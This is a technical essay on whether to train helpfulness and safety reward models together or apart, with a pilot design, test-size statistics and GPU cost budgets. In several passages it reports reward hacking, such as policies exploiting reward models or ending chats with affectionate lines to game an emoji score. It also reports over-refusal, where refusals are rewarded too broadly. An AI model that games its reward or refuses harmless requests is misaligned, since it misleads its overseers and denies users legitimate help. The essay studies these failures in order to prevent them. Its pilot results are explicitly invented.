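The backbones differ, and the more recent one may have seen many refusals by AI assistants during pretraining. The labels also differ. Anthropic's workers chose the more helpful response to mostly innocent requests, while trained annotators following detailed guidelines rated the 7,000 samples. If those annotators gave sensible refusals good ratings, or the data contained too few harmful requests to undo what the backbone had already learned, the helpfulness labels would hardly conflict with safety.

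Some helpfulness datasets, such as BeaverTails, conflict with safety by design because their annotators ignored morality when they ranked helpfulness, but not all do. A developer should find out how annotators treated harmful requests before deciding whether to pool the data.

There is also reason to doubt that a larger preference dataset will always make a safer reward model. On a harmlessness test called RMB, Wang and colleagues' 7B models without forum training scored 72.7% after fine-tuning on 7,000 samples, 69.7% on 100,000 and 62.9% on 800,000, even though the largest dataset's name indicates that it includes safety data. The three datasets differ in far more than size, so these results don't justify collecting fewer labels.

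### Scarce scores and confounded labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested their joint training method, which trains one head on plentiful comparisons and another on scarce attribute scores. They used a 2B backbone and trained policies on prompts from a different source, which makes reward hacking more likely. They then evaluated the results with a separate 7B reward model.

They also trained the two reward models separately and combined their scores. When they used the combined score to pick the best of up to 405 responses to each prompt, the pair did worse than the comparison model alone because the model trained on scarce scores was weak. The jointly trained model beat the separate pair both in this test and in reinforcement learning. It did about as well with only its comparison head, so the scarce labels seem to have improved the shared features, not just added a second score.

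This favours sharing a backbone when one set of labels is small, but responses that score well on one of the qualities involved usually score well on the others, and the judge didn't measure safety. Zhang and colleagues also kept only the scored responses that appeared in the comparison data. Their result is therefore more relevant to a developer adding a second kind of label to responses that already have one than to a developer whose safety comparisons use separate prompts.

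In many datasets, the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain how this can distort a reward model. Suppose medical experts ask about rare conditions and prefer technical answers, while other users ask simpler questions and prefer plain ones. A reward model trained on these judgments can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the experts' taste. When an ordinary patient asks about a rare condition, the model may give a higher score to an answer the patient can't follow.

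Annotators for both Anthropic and Meta wrote prompts and then chose between the responses. In Anthropic's red teaming, a small group of workers also produced most of the attacks, so a mixed model may partly learn those workers' judgments and apply them to every alarming prompt. An experiment that mixes such datasets can't distinguish a conflict between helpfulness and safety from a difference between the annotators. Assigning prompts to annotators at random removes this problem. Annotators would still disagree, but their disagreements would no longer correlate with the topic.

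### Shared pretraining, a shared backbone or a shared score

Much of the disagreement between these studies makes sense once they are sorted by what helpfulness and safety had in common.

| What was shared | Evidence | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pretraining | Wang and colleagues | Gains of 1 or 2 points after fine-tuning on 7,000 samples, inconsistent with more |
| Some training data, with separate weights | Touvron and colleagues | Better accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe |
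| Backbone, with two heads | Zhang and colleagues | Not measured; scarce scores for other qualities improved the reward |
| Backbone and score | Bai and colleagues; Tanwar and Atanasova | Better balance than either specialist, but fewer correct refusals in small models |

Interference is clearest in the last row, where the two qualities shared a single score. Those experiments can't show how much interference would remain with two heads. Pragma-VL got a better balance from separate heads, which suggests that the shared score is at least part of the problem, as the theory of shared features would predict.

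None of these studies varied the number of safety comparisons while keeping a large helpfulness set fixed, so they don't measure how many safety labels the helpfulness data would replace. The closest evidence on training a safety model from a finished helpfulness model is the work on forum votes, which suggests a small gain. That work used 150 times as many pairs as the 100,000 helpfulness comparisons in the running example, but the comparisons in the example may resemble the policy's own responses much more closely. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

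## Deciding for a particular project: a pilot and a full budget

A developer can hold the helpfulness data fixed, vary the number of safety comparisons, and measure how much the helpfulness data adds. The published work includes no such experiment. In the running example, the experiment requires a test set and some compute but no new training labels.

### The pilot

The pilot compares four ways of training a reward model, all from the same starting checkpoint:

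- Safety-only: the model trains on safety comparisons and nothing else.
- Mixed: one model with one score trains on both kinds of comparison.
- Shared backbone: the same data train one backbone with two heads.
- Pretrain, then specialise: a model trains on helpfulness, and a copy of it then trains on safety.

Each arrangement trains separately on 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 safety comparisons. The last three arrangements also use all 100,000 helpfulness comparisons at each size. Every arrangement should get the same safety comparisons at a given size, and no prompt should appear in both the training and the test data.

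One set of twelve 70B models takes about 441 GPU-hours, as much as the whole reinforcement learning run. The mixed and shared-backbone models account for most of that time because they process the helpfulness data again for each amount of safety data. With 8B models, the set takes 50 GPU-hours, and three repetitions take 151. It makes sense to run the whole pilot at 8B and then train only the best two arrangements at 70B, for about 64 GPU-hours per attempt. The 70B step matters because mixing hurts small models more, so an 8B pilot may make the mixed model look worse than it would be at 70B.

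Each arrangement should also get the same number of tuning attempts. The mixed and shared-backbone models need a weight on the safety loss, since 1,000 safety comparisons would make up only 1% of their data. The safety-only model may need more than one pass over its small dataset. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models under controlled conditions, and eight of the best eighteen were trained for two passes, although one is the usual practice.

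### Turning accuracy into labels

The numbers in this table are invented. They show accuracy on held-out safety comparisons.

| Safety comparisons | Safety-only | Mixed | Shared backbone | Pretrain, then specialise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58% | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| 3,000 | 62% | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 64% | 67% | 66% |

To find what the helpfulness data is worth, the developer plots accuracy against the number of safety comparisons on a logarithmic scale and joins the safety-only points. For any other model, the number of comparisons at which the safety-only line reaches the same accuracy is its equivalent in safety-only labels. Between two safety-only points with n₁ and n₂ comparisons and accuracies a₁ and a₂, a model with accuracy a is worth

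$$n_1 \left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^{(a - a_1)/(a_2 - a_1)}$$

The shared backbone reaches 61% with 1,000 comparisons. That is three-quarters of the way from 58% to 62%, so matching it would take 1,000 × 3^0.75, or about 2,300, safety-only labels.

| Safety comparisons used | Mixed | Shared backbone | Pretrain, then specialise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 2,300 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
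| 10,000 | 5,500 | 13,500 | 10,000 |

In this invented project, pretraining on helpfulness triples the value of the first 1,000 safety labels but adds nothing at 10,000. Mixing helps slightly at 1,000 labels but wastes almost half of them at 10,000. A developer who tested only the smallest size would therefore draw the wrong conclusion. The 13,500 figure is an extrapolation because it lies beyond the largest safety-only model.

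### What to test

An average over all safety comparisons can hide errors in opposite directions, so the test set should have four parts, each scored separately.

1. Clear harms, where the safe response should win. Some of these requests should be dangerous but politely and plainly worded, since small mixed models did badly on dangerous requests.
2. Harmless requests that look harmful, where the answer should beat the refusal.
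3. Pairs in which both responses are safe. The more useful response should win, and equally good ones should get similar scores.
4. Choices among the policy's own samples. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks one, and people label the pick.

RewardBench 2 includes a test of whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. For a question with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the gap in score between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A developer could apply the same test to refusals by writing several equally good ways to decline a request and one unsafe answer.

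The fourth part most closely resembles reinforcement learning, because it tests the responses that the reward model scores highest. For 500 prompts, a 70B policy generates the samples in about 3 GPU-hours, and each 70B reward model scores them in less than 1 GPU-hour.

Public benchmarks can't replace these tests. The safety part of RewardBench 2, for example, has 450 prompts, each with one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals could do well on it.

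### How many test pairs

If a reward model ranks 63% of 1,000 test pairs correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 60% to 66%. Errors of this size matter a great deal when the developer converts accuracy into labels. If the shared backbone's accuracy at 10,000 comparisons were 1.5 points lower or higher, its equivalent would be 8,600 or 21,000 labels instead of 13,500.

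Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect it. Suppose two models disagree on 150 of 1,000 pairs, and the first is right on 85 of them and the second on 65, so the first leads by 2 points. The standard error of the lead is about √150/1000, or 1.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. If each model were tested on different pairs, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

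The next table shows how many pairs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level, assuming accuracy is near 63% and the models disagree on 15% of pairs.

| Real gap | Same pairs for both models | Different pairs for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 470 | 1,500 each |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 9,100 each |
| 1 point | 12,000 | 37,000 each |

To detect a one-point gap, the developer would need more test pairs than it has safety comparisons for training, so it's better to treat such a gap as a tie and choose on other grounds.

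Noisy labels also shrink the measured gaps. If annotators are right 79% of the time, as the agreement rate in Safe RLHF suggests, a perfect reward model would score only 79%, and a real gain of 2 points would show up as about 1.2 points.

Repeating training with different seeds reduces the error from randomness in training, which a larger test set cannot do. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used eight seeds for almost all their settings and describe three as common. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.2 points with three seeds and 0.75 with eight. Each seed should also use a different random sample of 1,000 safety comparisons, since a single small sample may give unusually good or bad results.

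### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Even a precise accuracy figure may be a poor guide to the policy's quality. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of ability, the results correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on their benchmark. They then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similar ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy because they started from a different line of models than the policy did. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of using its checkpoint.

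Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a sharper divergence when they trained the same 8B policy with each of two generative reward models whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. The policy kept improving with the first reward model and collapsed with the second, although the reward rose steadily in both runs. The second model more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the first.

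*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, and that its vulnerability to reward hacking matters more. Training with the 72B reward model, the largest, gave the best chat results, while training with a 7B one tended to raise rewards by making responses longer.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) report the weakest correlations, in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per pair, and treated another reward model's scores as the true quality. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement of the language model trained with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

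They offer two explanations. First, misranking two responses that both score below the policy's average does little harm, because training makes both less likely. Second, training can stall at a mediocre response that the policy already writes often, so scoring that response too low can speed up learning. In a simplified setting, Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long. A bare refusal could cause one in safety training, since it is easy to write and always moderately good.

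Their adjusted measure counts a pair as correct if the rejected response scores below either the preferred response or the policy's average score for that prompt. It usually predicted the policy better than ordinary accuracy did, and a developer who has already sampled the policy can calculate it with little extra compute. For clear harms, I would still require the ordinary ranking to be right, because it doesn't depend on how good the policy's other responses are.

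Tests closer to the intended use may better predict policy quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-several selection and PPO. But the evidence overall is too mixed for a developer to rely on accuracy alone. The pilot should end with short reinforcement learning runs for the best two arrangements. With 50,000 responses per run and three seeds each, these take about 280 GPU-hours. People, or a judge not used in training, should then rate the policies.

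### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy far below chance on one kind of request | The score follows compliance or refusal, whatever the request | Add pairs in which the opposite response wins |
| Small score gaps, even on correctly ranked pairs | Helpfulness and safety labels pull one score in opposite directions | Separate heads |
| The policy refuses more harmless requests | The safety data reward refusals too broadly | Add alarming but harmless requests with good answers preferred |
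| Accuracy shifts sharply when the safety weight changes | The network can't apply both standards | A larger backbone, or separate models |
| Reward rises while independent ratings fall | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Stop earlier and label the policy's current responses |
| A generative judge gives good verdicts for bad reasons | Training checked only the verdicts | Check the reasons too |

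When accuracy is far below chance, as it was for some of Tanwar and Atanasova's single-quality models, more data of the same kind won't help. The developer has to know the chance level, which is 50% for pairs and 25% when the model picks one response out of four.

Reward scores bunched near zero are a problem only if the gaps between good and bad responses are small. If the ranking is accurate, multiplying all the scores by a constant restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. But this also amplifies the errors if the wrongly ranked pairs have gaps as large as the correctly ranked ones.

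The developer can check sensitivity to the mixture by retraining at 8B, once with the safety weight halved and once with it doubled. If the results change by more than they vary between seeds, the balance between helpfulness and safety will probably shift again whenever the data change.

Lai and colleagues trained generative judges by giving a reward only when the verdict was right and the reasons matched a reference explanation. On one benchmark, a 14B judge trained this way gave bad reasons for 29% of its correct verdicts, compared with 47% for one trained on verdicts alone.

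### The whole budget

The calculations here use $2.95 per GPU-hour for an H100, the price on 28 November 2026 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). GPU prices have moved a lot in recent months. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius announced an on-demand price of $4.50 from 1 October (TMTPost, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*).

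*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each human comparison costs $1.30, based on what Anthropic paid its red-teaming workers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), on a family of open reward models, reports $0.10 to $0.70 for pairs that took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Both figures are probably too low for the long responses in the running example, where a labelling company might charge $6 or more. A low label price makes compute a larger share of the budget, so $1.30 is a demanding test of whether a second reward model is affordable.

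The table assumes five attempts at training the reward models, three reinforcement learning runs in which every response gets every score, and one later change to the safety rules. "Tuning" covers the four extra training attempts and the scoring in the two extra runs. All figures except the last column are in GPU-hours.

| Arrangement | First training | Scoring, first run | Tuning | Retraining for new safety rules | Total | Whole budget |
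|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 70B backbone, one or two heads | 64 | 49 | 354 | 64 | 531 | $161,000 |
| 70B backbone with a safety adapter | 62 | 97 | 443 | 4 | 607 | $161,200 |
| Two 70B models | 64 | 97 | 451 | 6 | 618 | $161,300 |
| 70B helpfulness, 8B safety | 59 | 54 | 344 | 1 | 458 | $160,800 |

The last column adds $143,000 for the original labels, $13,000 for relabelling the safety comparisons, and $3,400 for the rest of the three reinforcement learning runs. It leaves out the final policy run under the new rules, which every arrangement needs. The pilot would add roughly $6,300, including $3,900 for 3,000 test pairs.

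The most and least expensive arrangements differ by less than $500, or 0.3% of the budget. At $6 per label, the difference would be under 0.1%. GPU costs are therefore a poor basis for choosing between one reward model and two for this project.

Mixing's effect on the value of the labels matters far more than its saving in scoring. In the invented pilot, mixing made 10,000 safety labels only as useful as 5,500. Replacing the lost 4,500 would cost $5,850 at $1.30 each, while a mixed model saves about $143 in scoring per run. If the pilot had shown a gain of 4,500 labels instead, the same reasoning would favour sharing one model.

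*Balancing the Budget* (2025) found a similar imbalance for smaller models. Fine-tuning an 8B model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour. That is $0.000175 per example, compared with $0.50 to $1.00 for a human label. The paper gives a figure of $0.00001 per example, but this doesn't follow from its own numbers.

### When a second scorer is no longer cheap

Scoring with a second 70B scalar reward model costs as much per run as 110 human labels at $1.30 each, or 24 at $6 each. The developer pays for the labels once but pays for scoring in every run. The table shows how many runs of 500,000 responses it takes for scoring with the second reward model to cost as much as 10,000 safety labels.

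| Second scorer | Cost per run | Human labels at $6 | Human labels at $1.30 | Model labels at $0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar | $16 | 3,700 runs | 790 runs | 6 runs |
| 70B scalar | $143 | 420 runs | 91 runs | Less than 1 run |
| 70B generative, 1,000-token assessments | $717 | 84 runs | 18 runs | Less than 1 run |

Longer runs and longer responses have the same effect as more runs. At $1.30 per label, running a 70B scalar scorer costs as much as the labels after about 45 million responses of 1,000 tokens. The generative judge reaches that point after about 9 million, which a large developer could generate in a few rounds of training.

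Cheap model labels reverse the comparison. Banerjee and colleagues had an 8B model write pairs of responses and a 32B model judge each pair 32 times, at a total cost of $0.0102 per helpfulness pair. Judging made up over 98% of that cost, so fewer judgments per pair would make the labels cheaper. With such labels, a developer who wants to save money should look first at the size of the second scorer and the length of its assessments.

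Banerjee and colleagues tested cheap model-made comparisons against human ones by training 7B and 8B policies directly on them, without a reward model. At equal budgets of up to $1,000, the model-made data matched or beat every human source on helpfulness, but adding more of it soon stopped helping. At $13,000, human data overtook it on helpfulness for two of the three policies, but it didn't overtake it on summarization for any of them. Splitting a $13,000 budget between the two sources didn't beat using the better source alone. None of these tests measured safety.

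Human sources also varied in quality. Policies trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes did worse than untrained ones, while data from annotators with explicit guidelines kept improving the policies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no gain. A developer should try a few hundred pairs from a source before paying for 10,000.

### Recurring costs

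When the safety rules change, a developer with separate reward models has to retrain only the safety model. With a mixed model, the developer must also test helpfulness again, because retraining can change how the model scores it. Relabelling costs the same in either case and is the larger expense, even if a model does it and people only audit the labels. The developer then has to retrain the policy under the new rules.

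Changes to the policy can make every reward model less accurate, whether a project uses one or several. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. They used a 410M-parameter policy, smaller reward models, and a 7B-parameter model in place of human annotators.

Retraining on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth. Results at this scale may not carry over to a 70B policy, but they support keeping old comparisons.

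The drawback is that retraining costs more each round. In the running example, suppose each round adds 10,000 helpfulness and 1,000 safety comparisons. The first update processes 121,000 comparisons in about 71 GPU-hours, for $210. The new labels cost $14,300 at $1.30 each, so discarding old data to save compute would not be worthwhile.

If the developer moves to a policy from a different model family, Malik and colleagues' results suggest rebuilding both reward models from checkpoints in that family. The existing labels remain usable, though the developer should add comparisons of the new policy's responses.

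### Three projects

A small team with an 8B policy and a budget of $10,000 will spend most of it on labels, because a full-size reinforcement learning run takes only about 50 GPU-hours, or $150. The team could take helpfulness comparisons from a public dataset whose licence permits it, have a model label the safety comparisons under written rules, and spend its human labels on a test set. A reward model with one backbone and two heads is a good starting point because it keeps the helpfulness and safety scores separate and fits on a small machine. An 8B pilot with three seeds costs about $450. If the pilot shows a conflict that a higher safety weight can't fix, the team could add a second 8B scorer, which costs only $16 more per run but needs another 16 GB of memory.

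For a large developer, the policy runs become a major cost. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, one round of the training that Han and colleagues describe at Meta costs $18,000 to $36,000, so trying three sets of reward weights costs $54,000 to $109,000. Meta's arrangement, a 70B helpfulness model with a separate 8B safety model, suits this situation because changing the weights or the safety rules doesn't require retraining the 70B model.

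Large developers can also compare reward scores with data from real use. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant, the average score from its emoji model correlated at 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions from users. None of those versions had trained directly on that score. A policy that did train on it could learn to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Developers therefore shouldn't train a policy against the reward model they use to approve its release.

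A project with strict safety limits should have a separate safety model, even if the pilot shows that sharing would save labels. With pointwise labels, the developer can set a cutoff on the safety model's score and so limit harmful responses without changing the helpfulness score. The pilot should compare arrangements by how many harmful responses each one misses at an acceptable rate of over-refusal, rather than by average accuracy.

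If a safety model misses none of the 300 independent harmful responses in a test set, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of responses like them. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses without a miss. People with relevant expertise should confirm the labels, because one wrong label could look like a miss or hide a real one. At 70B, training a second safety model only for auditing takes another 6 GPU-hours. Its errors may overlap with the first model's, so it can't replace human audits.
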